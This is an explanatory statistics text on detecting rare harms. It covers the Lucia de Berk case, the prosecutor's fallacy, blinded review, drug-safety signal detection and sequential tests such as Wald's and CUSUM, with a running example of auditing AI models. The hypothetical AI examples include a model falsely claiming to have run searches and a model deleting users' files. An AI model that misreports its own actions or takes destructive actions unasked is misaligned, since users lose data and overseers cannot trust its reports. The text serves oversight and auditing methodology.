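*Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that people who already believed in De Berk's guilt compiled the Juliana figures in a hurry. They moved some events into a neighboring shift and left out others that seemed to have an explanation. Several medical experts said they had classified events as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, because De Berk had been there. When one incident turned out to have happened during her vacation, it stopped counting as an incident.

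Counting this way would concentrate incidents in her shifts whether or not she had harmed anyone. The calculation was also sensitive to small errors. Gill and colleagues asked what would happen if staff had forgotten a few incidents in the 887 Juliana shifts that De Berk did not work. One forgotten incident would change that ward's figure from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million. Four would change it to 1 in 30,000, and eight to 1 in 1,900.

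The expert's own reports show the same sensitivity to small changes in the data. In early May 2002, Elffers counted nine incidents at the Juliana and six in De Berk's shifts on ward 42, and he calculated a combined probability below 1 in 6 billion. Three weeks later, each count was one lower and the combined probability was about 20 times as large. De Berk had also worked three shifts on ward 41 rather than one, and correcting that error alone changes the ward's probability from 1 in 73 to about 1 in 25.

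### Nurses and shifts are not interchangeable

Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift and for every nurse. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report commissioned by the Royal Statistical Society, gives reasons to doubt this. At one hospital, most deaths occurred in the morning, when full-time nurses do a large share of their work. A conscientious nurse checks patients more often, so she finds emergencies on her own shift that would otherwise be found on the next. Around the time De Berk qualified for harder tasks, her hospital also began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to wards like hers.

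Gill and colleagues built a model in which each nurse has a personal incident rate. They assumed that these rates follow an exponential distribution, and that a nurse's incidents follow a Poisson distribution around her own rate. With 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, an average nurse would see m = 201 × 27/1,734 ≈ 3.13 incidents in De Berk's 201 shifts. The chance of k or more is then

(m / (1 + m))^k,

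and for De Berk's 14 incidents it is 2.1%, or 1 in 49.

How much the answer depends on the assumed variation is clear from two more calculations, with the same counts and the Poisson model.

| Assumption about nurses | Chance of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| Identical; the 27 incidents allocated at random, all wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Identical; Poisson counts | 1 in 183,000 |
| Rates vary, with a standard deviation of half the mean (gamma distribution) | 1 in 720 |
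| Rates vary, with a standard deviation equal to the mean (exponential distribution) | 1 in 49 |

Gill and colleagues call the variation they assumed modest, but it seems large. Under an exponential distribution, if two nurses are picked at random, the higher rate is at least twice the lower two-thirds of the time, and at least ten times the lower 18% of the time. They knew of no study that had measured the real variation, so 1 in 49 is not the right answer either. But it does show that Elffers's tiny probability depended on an assumption he had no evidence for.

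AI models' failure rates also vary for innocent reasons. Suppose the old model averages 10 failures per 100,000 turns, but its rate drifts from week to week with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because students use it differently in the holidays. A million turns from a single week would contain 100 failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 + 20²) ≈ 22, whereas the Poisson formula gives 10. A count of 130 would therefore be 1.3 standard deviations above expectation instead of 3.

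### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even a correct p-value would not have been the probability that De Berk was innocent. Lawyers call treating it as one the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. Elffers did not make this mistake. He wrote that his result did not show that De Berk had caused the incidents, and he listed five other possible explanations, such as a preference for night shifts or a colleague with a grudge. The trial court's wording was ambiguous, but Meester and colleagues say the appeal court certainly made the mistake when two of them testified for the defense.

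Suppose there are 10 million nurses and two of them are murdering patients. Both murderers leave a striking cluster of deaths. An innocent nurse has a one-in-a-million chance of a similar cluster, so about 10 innocent nurses will have one. An investigator who finds a nurse with such a cluster has found one of 12 people, 10 of whom did nothing. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

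= (1 / 5,000,000) × (1 / 0.000001)

= 1/5

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if she is innocent. Odds of 1 to 5 mean a one-in-six probability of guilt, even though the expert could truthfully testify that the coincidence was a one-in-a-million event. The prior in the example is reasonable, since Green and colleagues put it on the order of one in millions.

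If investigators also found a falsified drug record that was 1,000 times as probable under guilt as under innocence, the odds of guilt would rise to 200 to 1. But such evidence must not depend on the statistics. The 2004 appeal court said that probability calculations played no part in its verdict. It relied on toxicology to prove a poisoning, and then required less evidence for the other deaths because so many natural deaths during De Berk's shifts seemed improbable, which was still a statistical argument.

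The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to assess the whole case with Bayes' rule. As Meester and colleagues report, he started from prior odds of 1 in 100,000 and assigned likelihood ratios of 7,000 to the incidents, 50 to the toxicology, 5 to a diary entry about a "compulsion" and one half to De Berk's failure to confess. Together these give odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90% probability of guilt. Meester and colleagues objected that such numbers could hardly be justified, and they are right that nobody should convict or acquit on them. Still, the result depended heavily on the toxicology, which was later discredited, and leaving it out lowers the probability to about 15%.

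A US judge had found the same kind of evidence insufficient in 1988. Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, stood trial for murder after an epidemiologist put the odds of so many cardiac arrests occurring by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed that she was present but did not connect her to any criminal act.

### Finding a suspicion and testing it

Elffers's multiplication by 27 resembles the Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy for multiple comparisons. Someone who runs k tests multiplies each p-value by k or, equivalently, divides the significance threshold by k. This keeps the chance of any false alarm from exceeding the original threshold, whether or not the tests are independent. For the 20 categories of misbehavior that OpenAI tracked, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25% per category, which lowers the overall chance of a false alarm from 64%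 to just under 5%. The stricter threshold requires more data. Detecting a doubling from a known rate of 10 per 100,000 turns to 20, with 80% power, takes about 160,000 turns instead of 80,000.

The correction works when the investigator chooses the tests beforehand. If the hospital had planned to compare all 27 nurses, it could have calculated a p-value for each and multiplied the smallest by 27. Instead, one nurse's record stood out, and Elffers applied the correction later, when nothing determined how large it should be. Meester and colleagues ask why he counted the nurses on one ward and not those in the whole hospital or the whole country. With 100,000 nurses, the Juliana figure of 1 in 9 million would become 1 in 90.

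Their solution was to leave out the Juliana data, which had raised the suspicion, and test only the Red Cross wards. In the corrected shift data, 6 of the 19 incidents there happened during De Berk's shifts. They kept the two wards separate in the calculation because their patients and incident rates differed, and found a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45, well above Elffers's threshold of 0.001. The result is weak evidence that incidents were more common in her shifts, and all the doubts about how staff had chosen the incidents still apply.

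Including the data that first raised a suspicion can badly distort a test, even when they are a small part of the total. Suppose someone first suspects the new AI model because it fails six times in 20,000 turns, where the old rate predicts two failures. The p-value is 1.7%, but if people are casually watching 100 behaviors, one or two will look this bad by chance. An auditor then collects 80,000 fresh turns and finds 12 failures where the old rate predicts 8, an inconclusive result with a p-value of 11%. Adding the first sample gives 18 failures against an expected 10 and lowers the p-value to 1.4%, so the result appears significant only because the auditor counted the data that caused the suspicion.

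### Blind classification and other explanations

Richard Gill says in Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023) that in an ordinary murder case there is a body "which has clearly been murdered". In a case like De Berk's, investigators have to establish whether anyone committed a crime at all, and they may select the evidence that fits their suspicion. Green and colleagues recommend two main safeguards against this.

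One safeguard is blinding, in which a lead investigator knows the whole case but the pathologists and toxicologists do not learn whether the suspect had access to a patient until they have recorded their conclusions about the death. Green and colleagues illustrate the bias this guards against with a ward where deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. Unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, which gives 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 after. If suspicion of the nurse leads the experts to call 5% suspicious before and 15% after, the counts become 5 and 30, a sixfold increase instead of a twofold one.

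Some forensic pathologists oppose blinding because they consider the context of a death medically relevant. Green and colleagues answer that the court will weigh that context itself, so it is counted twice if the pathologist has already used it.

The other safeguard is a list of alternative explanations, drawn up by experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital. It should cover changes in patients, staffing, procedures and transfers between wards, as well as other people's mistakes. On one English neonatal ward, a statistician identified the date when deaths began to rise, and a neonatologist recognized it as the date when the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula.

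The judges asked De Berk to explain the deaths, and she could not. Her failure was weaker evidence than Texas's in *Castaneda*, because she did not control the hospital's records and could not know everything that had changed there. An outside supplier accused of causing an AI model's failures may be in the same position.

### A model with viral failures

Suppose screenshots spread that show a new model claiming to have run searches it never ran, and people conclude that it does this more often than the old model. The screenshots are a good reason to investigate. But like the Juliana data, they prompted the hypothesis, so they should not count in the test.

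The auditor should first write down what counts as a false claim of a search, including whether "I looked into this" qualifies and how to treat a search that ran but returned nothing. The screenshots can help settle these questions, provided that the auditor fixes the rule, the sample size and the threshold before seeing any test data. Changing the rule afterwards would be like reclassifying the incident that happened during De Berk's vacation.

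Next, the auditor draws random turns from both models, removes names and dates, and mixes them before grading. Blinding matters most for ambiguous outputs. Suppose each model produces 30 borderline cases per 100,000 turns and no clear ones. If graders count a third of these against the old model and two-thirds against the new one, they will report rates of 10 and 20, and the doubling will come entirely from their grading. Grading software also needs blinding if its input includes the model's name. Human graders may still recognize a model by its style, which the auditor can check by asking them to guess which model produced each turn. Graders need to see the search logs because they cannot tell false claims from true ones without them.

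The test needs at least 80,000 turns from the new model that nobody has searched for examples. Turns from before the screenshots spread are better, because some later users will be trying to reproduce the failure. Running both models on the same earlier requests would rule out a change in users as the explanation. If the new model still fails more often, a changed system prompt or a broken search tool could still be the cause.

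## How drug regulators find signals in side-effect reports

Drug regulators can rarely start with a random sample. They learn about rare side effects after a drug goes on sale mainly from people who already suspect the drug, so their data are more like the viral screenshots than the auditor's fresh turns. They still get useful leads from these data, and anyone who collects complaints about AI models could use the same arithmetic.

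A spontaneous report is one that somebody chooses to send. In the EU, these reports go into EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) urges people to report even when they are unsure that the medicine was the cause. In the US, drug reports went into the FAERS database until March 11, 2026, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved them to a new platform, AEMS. The platform also displays reports from VAERS, the vaccine system that the agency runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year, including those on medical devices, food and tobacco.

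None of these databases records how many people took a drug and were fine. Forty reports of liver damage could come from 50,000 patients or from 50 million, and nobody knows how many other patients had the same damage and never reported it. The physician Jake Scott, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, notes that VAERS usually cannot turn its reports into rates for this reason. (Some vaccine studies avoid the problem by using medical records from a known population.)

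### Comparing shares of reports

When analysts don't know how many people take a drug, they compare the reports about it with the reports about other drugs. If the drug causes liver damage, liver damage should make up a larger share of its reports than of theirs. This excess is called disproportionality. Suppose an agency has 100,000 complaints about AI models, 10,000 of them about model X.

| | Deleted files | Anything else | All reports |
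|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Other models | c = 120 | d = 89,880 | 90,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the two most common measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

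PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.4% / 0.133% = 3

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc ≈ 3.01

The two nearly agree because deleted files are a small part of the complaints about any model.

In 2001 the statistician Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a screening rule that is still in wide use. A drug and an event pass if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least 3 reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from one in which the event is equally common in both rows. With N reports in all, and a small correction for counts being whole numbers, it is

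χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which comes to 38.4 for the deleted files. In a two-by-two table, chi-squared is the square of a gap in standard deviations. A threshold of 4 is therefore the lower end of the *Castaneda* rule, and 38.4 is a gap of about six standard deviations. Other analysts require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 1, usually with the same minimum of 3 reports. Here the interval for the PRR runs from 2.1 to 4.3.

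A report that quotes a PRR should also give the formula, because sources define it differently. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) divides the table the other way. In this example, its formula divides model X's share of the deleted-file reports (40 of 160) by model X's share of all other reports (9,960 of 99,840), which gives 2.5. The ROR is the same either way.

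### What a ratio of 3 means

Suppose a model handles T turns, and users report deleted files after a fraction e of them and report anything at all after a fraction r. Then a = Te and a + b = Tr, so the share is e/r and the unknown T cancels. For two models,

PRR = (e₁ / e₂) / (r₁ / r₂).

This is why the method works without a denominator, and why the PRR equals the ratio of the two models' deleted-file reports per turn only if users complain about both models at the same overall rate per turn.

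In the running example, a real doubling of the misbehavior rate can fail the Evans rule. If the old and new models each handle 100 million turns, the misbehavior occurs 10,000 times with the old model and 20,000 times with the new one. If users report 1% of cases, there will be 100 reports about the old model and 200 about the new. With 9,900 other complaints about each model, the PRR would be 1.98 on average, just below the rule's threshold of 2. Collecting more reports would only make the failure more certain, because the threshold is the same at every sample size. The confidence-interval rule would easily detect the doubling, since the lower end of the interval is 1.56.

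If the new model doubled every other kind of complaint as well, the PRR would be 1 and neither rule would produce a signal. If the misbehavior had not become more common, but users reported 2% of cases with the new model instead of 1%, the PRR would again be 1.98.

For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues want researchers to call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and never a risk. They criticize many published analyses for using causal language, estimating how common a side effect is, or ranking drugs by safety, none of which the data can support.

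### Small counts and shrinkage

A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of events will contain many alarming ratios by chance. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) uses a dataset of six statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and 6,039 events, which makes about 36,000 drug-event pairs. Suppose that statins caused none of these events and that an average of half a report per pair was expected by chance. About 1.4% of the pairs, or some 520, would still have three or more reports. Each of these would have a ratio of about 6 or higher and would pass the Evans rule.

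Bayesian methods respond by pulling each ratio towards the ordinary value of 1, and they pull hardest when there is little data. Tan and colleagues give a simple version in their 2026 review. Before looking at a pair's reports, the analyst assumes that its true ratio follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and both parameters equal to 0.5. After O reports, where E were expected, the estimate becomes

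(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5).

One report where 0.01 were expected has a raw ratio of 100, but the formula reduces it to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9.

Two standard measures use this idea. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, so 0 means no excess and each additional unit means the ratio doubles. Analysts flag a pair when the lower limit of the IC's 95% interval is above 0. The multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, an empirical Bayes method, estimates from the database how much to shrink. It fits a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for the many pairs with a true ratio near 1 and one for the few real associations. Analysts usually flag a pair when EB05, the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding, is at least 2.

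The table applies the simple prior to three cases. For deleted files, the expected count is 16, which is model X's one-tenth share of all 160 reports of that problem.

| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower limit of IC | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | −2.2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 40 (deleted files) | 16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.86 |

Shrinkage hardly changes the estimate for the deleted files, because 40 reports are enough to outweigh the prior. Both of the smaller cases fail the IC and EB05 tests, including the one with three reports that passes the Evans rule. The deleted files pass the Evans rule and the IC test but fall just short on EB05. Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. An EB05 threshold of 2 requires good evidence that the event is at least twice as common in the reports as expected, while the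 IC threshold requires only good evidence of some excess.

### Who reports, and why

*Gap in Safety Detection* (Pkhakadze, 2026) gives a rough estimate that 5–10% of serious reactions reach voluntary reporting systems. Under-reporting would cancel out of the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) if it were equal for every drug and event, but it isn't, and attempts to fix it can make it more uneven. In October 2026, US health officials proposed paying doctors for reports to VAERS, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026). Scott objects that payment would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rose. In Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that earlier efforts to increase reporting failed because they did not help doctors care for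 the patient in front of them. An AI company that refunded users for deleted files, but not for rude answers, would have the same problem as the payment plan. If the refund tripled reports of deleted files, it could produce a PRR of 3 by itself.

Publicity has a similar effect. VAERS reports rise and fall with media attention, and new drugs tend to attract more reports than old ones. A new AI model will probably get more complaints of every kind in its first weeks, which affects the PRR much less than the raw count. A viral story about one kind of failure distorts the PRR more, because it raises the numerator but not the denominator. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the PRR with only the reports that arrived before the story.

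Duplicates matter most when counts are low. *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports* describes the FDA's recommended procedure, which keeps only the latest version of each numbered case. This misses duplicates when a doctor and a patient report the same reaction under different case numbers. If 30 of the 40 deleted-file reports repeated incidents already covered by the other 10, removing them would lower the PRR from 3 to 0.75.

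Reports about other models can also hide a signal, which specialists call masking. Suppose one of the other AI models had a bug that added 300 deleted-file reports to the comparison group. The group's share would rise to 420 in 90,300, and model X's PRR would fall to 0.86 even though model X had not changed. Leaving the buggy model out of the comparison restores the signal, but the analyst has to know about the bug.

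A signal can go unnoticed when reports of similar side effects are split among different terms. Drug-safety staff code events with a standard dictionary, MedDRA, and most screening programs treat each term separately. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, point out that "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema", both swellings around the eye, are far apart in the dictionary's hierarchy. Complaints about AI have no agreed dictionary, so "deleted my files", "wiped the folder" and "lost my project" could easily end up in three categories.

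The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends repeating an analysis in another country's database, because the estimate depends on reporting habits as much as on the drug. Tan and colleagues did this for opioids in their 2026 review. All three of their methods linked the painkiller pentazocine with drug dependence in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, but none of them did in FAERS. Agreement between the two databases would not have been fully independent confirmation, because VigiBase includes the FAERS reports.

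### How often the signals are right

Haguinet and colleagues tested the IC on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. They counted a signal as correct if it appeared before the side effect was added to the drug's FDA-approved label, and as false if it concerned an event unrelated to any side effect added to the label. The ordinary IC found 1,170 of the 2,337 added side effects before the labels changed, and raised roughly 6,100 false signals. They also tested a version that uses information from terms with similar meanings. It found more side effects, and found them about five months sooner on average, but it also raised more false signals.

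| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of signals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IC, Haguinet and colleagues | 50.1% | 74.9% | 16.1% |
| IC with similar terms, Haguinet and colleagues | 57.0% | 67.6% | 14.5% |
| IC in PROTECT, an earlier European project | 30% | – | 18% |

The low share of correct signals probably understates how useful the signals are, because some of those counted as false were side effects already on the label. PROTECT also compared methods across several databases and found that the threshold often mattered more than the algorithm.

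*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* reports far better results for the reporting odds ratio, with a sensitivity of 60–87% and 93–100% of signals correct. Much of the gap may come from the share of tested pairs that were real side effects, which was only about 9% for Haguinet and colleagues. If half had been real, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about 67% of their signals correct instead of 16%. An AI company that screens every kind of complaint about every model should expect a figure closer to 16%.

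Potential signals that the FDA announces are much more likely to lead to regulatory action than the raw outputs of a screening program. The agency's staff have already judged them worth announcing. HealthDay (2022) reported on a study of 603 potential signals from FAERS between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78.0% of those resolved had led to regulatory action.

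### From a signal to a decision

Cutroneo and colleagues say that when a ratio passes the threshold, reviewers should first check whether the side effect is already on the label. Clinicians should then read the individual reports to see whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. If the reaction returns when the patient restarts the drug, that is especially strong evidence that the drug caused it. The free text is often the most useful part of a report for this review, but FAERS does not publish it for privacy reasons, so outside researchers may have to file a freedom-of-information request to get it.

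For some events, a few well-documented cases can be strong evidence that a drug caused them. Drug-safety specialists keep lists of rare, serious conditions that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. A few such cases are hard to explain as coincidence, whereas a few headaches would be weak evidence because headaches are so common.

Case review can show that a drug probably harmed particular patients, but not how often it causes harm. Measuring that requires a study that also counts people who took the drug and stayed well. The FDA's Sentinel program, for instance, uses health insurance claims, which record prescriptions as well as illnesses. If the harm is real, regulators may add a warning to the label, restrict who can take the drug, or get it withdrawn, depending on the size of the risk and what the drug is for.

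RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, went from an early warning to withdrawal in a few months. In July 1999 the CDC described 15 VAERS reports of infants who had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after vaccination. The CDC said the cases suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and it recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Fifteen reports were enough for a pause because postponing a dose for a few months did limited harm. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine only after studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk.

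An AI company could follow the same order with its 40 reports of deleted files, and some steps would be easier. Its logs should show whether the model ran the delete command and whether the user had asked for it. Engineers could rerun the same task on copies of the files, which is like restarting the drug without harming anyone. The company also knows how many turns the model has handled, so it can grade a random sample of them and use a real rate instead of the PRR. In the running example, the sample would need at least 80,000 turns. Meanwhile, the company could ask users to confirm every deletion, which is about as easy to reverse as postponing a dose.

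### *Matrixx* and a lower standard

*Matrixx*, the 2011 Supreme Court case about disclosing side-effect reports to investors, involved a company that got about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy called Zicam. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and researchers had described about ten such cases. The company kept forecasting strong growth and publicly dismissed the idea of a link. Its share price fell when the reports became widely known, and shareholders sued.

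Matrixx argued that reports of side effects could not matter to a reasonable investor unless they showed a statistically significant increase. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. It reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors might reasonably care about such evidence too. But it did not require companies to disclose every report. Whether reports matter depends on their source, content and context, which in this case included warnings from medical researchers and earlier studies linking zinc, Zicam's active ingredient, to loss of smell.

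The lower standard makes sense because investors were deciding whether to buy shares. Even a 10% chance that the reports would destroy Zicam's market would mean an expected loss of 7% of the company's sales, and an investor would want to know that before buying. An AI company might likewise have to tell its shareholders about credible reports that its main product had deleted files, even if its engineers had not yet found the cause.

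The ruling only allowed the shareholders' suit to continue. A customer who sued Matrixx over a lost sense of smell would still have had to prove that Zicam caused it.

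## Sequential tests for Harold Shipman's patients and for vaccines

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose of RotaShield before the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Catching a vaccine's safety problems sooner requires checking the data as they arrive. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow for repeated checks, because its false-alarm rate holds only if the data are tested once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

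### Repeated looks

Suppose an auditor tests a true null hypothesis at the two-sided 5% level, then repeatedly collects the same amount of new data and retests everything collected so far.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance of a false alarm instead of 19%. The risk grows more slowly with repeated looks because each look shares most of its data with the one before, but it keeps growing. Once the sample has grown 100-fold, the early data hardly matter, and the auditor is in effect running a new test with a new chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to reject a true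 null hypothesis eventually.

The statistician Klim McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note with putting the problem and a remedy in terms that clinicians could use. For ten planned looks, McPherson's remedy was to require a p-value below 1.07% at each one, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The Bonferroni correction would require 0.5%, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. A later method, alpha spending, lets researchers use up the 5% gradually, so they don't have to fix the dates of the looks beforehand.

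### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Stopping a test early doesn't affect either error rate if the remaining data can't change the result. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the example of an inspector who will reject a batch if the number of defective items reaches a set limit. In the running example, the exact fixed test takes 91,000 turns and rejects the null hypothesis at 15 failures. If the fifteenth failure comes at turn 60,000, the auditor can stop there because the remaining 31,000 turns can't change the result.

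In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test that saves far more. It compares two specific hypotheses, here a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns and a rate of 20, by means of a running likelihood ratio: the probability of the data so far under the doubled rate, divided by their probability under the old rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.0002/0.0001 = 2. Each turn without a failure multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999, which lowers it by about 0.01%. After n turns with k failures, the ratio is

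2^k × (0.9998/0.9999)^(n − k) ≈ 2^k × e^(−0.0001n).

About 6,930 turns without a failure cancel the effect of one failure on the ratio. The auditor raises an alarm if the ratio reaches an upper boundary B, concludes that the rate has not doubled if the ratio falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise grades another turn.

The boundaries follow from the error rates the auditor is willing to accept. Write α for the chance of a false alarm and β for the chance of missing a real doubling. Every sequence of turns that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. Adding up all such sequences, the chance of an alarm under the doubled rate, 1 − β, must be at least B times the chance under the old rate, α:

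α ≤ (1 − β) / B

Sequences that end at the lower boundary are at most A times as probable under the doubled rate, so

β ≤ A × (1 − α).

Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, treats both as equalities, which is the usual practice. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this gives

B = (1 − β) / α = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

A = β / (1 − α) = 0.2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

The auditor can work out the stopping points before grading a single turn.

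| Failures so far | Raise an alarm if the count gets here by turn | Conclude there is no doubling if the count is still here at turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15,600 |
| 1 | – | 22,500 |
| 5 | 6,900 | 50,200 |
| 10 | 41,600 | 84,900 |
| 15 | 76,200 | 119,500 |

To find the average length of the test, it is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio, which starts at 0 and changes by a small amount each turn. If the rate has doubled, the average change per turn is

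0.0002 × ln 2 − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000386.

The test ends at ln 16 ≈ 2.77 with probability 80% and at ln 0.21 ≈ −1.56 with probability 20%, so the average final value is

0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 ≈ 1.91.

By Wald's equation, the average final value equals the average change per turn times the average number of turns. Dividing the unrounded final value by the unrounded change per turn gives an average of about 49,300 turns, compared with 80,000 for the fixed test. If the rate has not changed, the same calculation gives 43,700.

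These figures are slightly too low, because a failure usually carries the ratio past the upper boundary instead of exactly to it. An exact calculation gives averages of 54,000 turns for a doubled rate and 45,000 for an unchanged one, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0% and power of just under 80%. The exact fixed test needs 91,000 turns, so the saving is about as large. Coad proves that, under either hypothesis, no test with the same error rates can average fewer turns than Wald's formula gives. Individual runs vary a lot, and some take longer than the fixed test.

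The auditor also can't treat the failure rate at the time of an alarm as a fair estimate of the true rate. An alarm at the fifth failure requires all five to occur within about 6,900 turns, so the observed rate is at least 72 per 100,000 even if the true rate is 20. Because the test stops when the count is unusually high, the observed rate at an early alarm exaggerates the increase, and measuring the increase requires more data.

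### Shipman and the Bristol heart surgeons

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, most of them older women. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Professor Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors. Among people aged 65 or over, the excess by 1998 was 175 women and 49 men, close to the number of victims of that age whom a public inquiry later confirmed.

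Spiegelhalter, Kinsman and colleagues (2003) asked when a version of Wald's test could have raised an alarm. They applied it to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over and to babies under one who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which was under investigation for its high death rate. In a report for that investigation, Spiegelhalter (1999) had already compared Bristol's results with those of other specialist centers.

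Surgical patients differ in their risk of death, so the test has to adjust for that risk. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the standard formula. If a patient's expected probability of death is p and the test is designed to detect odds of death R times as high as expected, a death multiplies the likelihood ratio by R/(1 − p + Rp) and a survival multiplies it by 1/(1 − p + Rp). With R = 2, the factors are as follows.

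| Expected risk of death | If the patient dies | If the patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.96 | × 0.98 |
| 10% | × 1.82 | × 0.91 |
| 50% | × 1.33 | × 0.67 |

A death counts much more heavily against the surgeon if the patient was likely to survive than if the patient had an even chance. An AI auditor could similarly set a higher expected failure rate for requests about medication than for requests for recipes.

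The boundaries depend on the error rates. If both are 1%, the ratio has to reach 99 for an alarm, and if both are 1 in 10,000, it has to reach 9,999. With reasonable boundaries, Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart operations came out. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or in 1997, only about a year before it. The date depended on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with.

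In a *Spectator* review of a later book by Spiegelhalter, Ritchie writes that the method would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. That assumes someone had the data and would have acted on it at once. Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 alarm theoretical because data on the death rates of individual family doctors had never been available.

A monitor that runs for decades also has to detect a doctor who starts killing after years of normal practice. In Wald's test, a long good record would either have ended the monitoring or lowered the ratio so far that later deaths would have taken years to raise it again. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) avoids this by adding the logarithms of the same factors and resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. But the chart has no lower boundary, so it will eventually raise a false alarm.

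With an alarm threshold of 3, a CUSUM in the running example would detect a doubling after about 59,000 turns on average. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about once every 690,000 turns on average. Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times as rare and delays detection of a doubling by about 60,000 turns.

Monitoring every doctor in a country will produce many false alarms unless the test is strict. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 270 of them. Lowering the rate to 1 in 10,000 would reduce that to about three. In the running example, cutting both error rates from 1% to 1 in 10,000 requires only about twice as much data, with the average number of turns needed to detect a doubling rising from 117,000 to 238,000.

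But stricter boundaries only reduce false alarms caused by chance. A team at Imperial College London tried CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team allowed for more variation than a Poisson distribution would produce. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 doctors still crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

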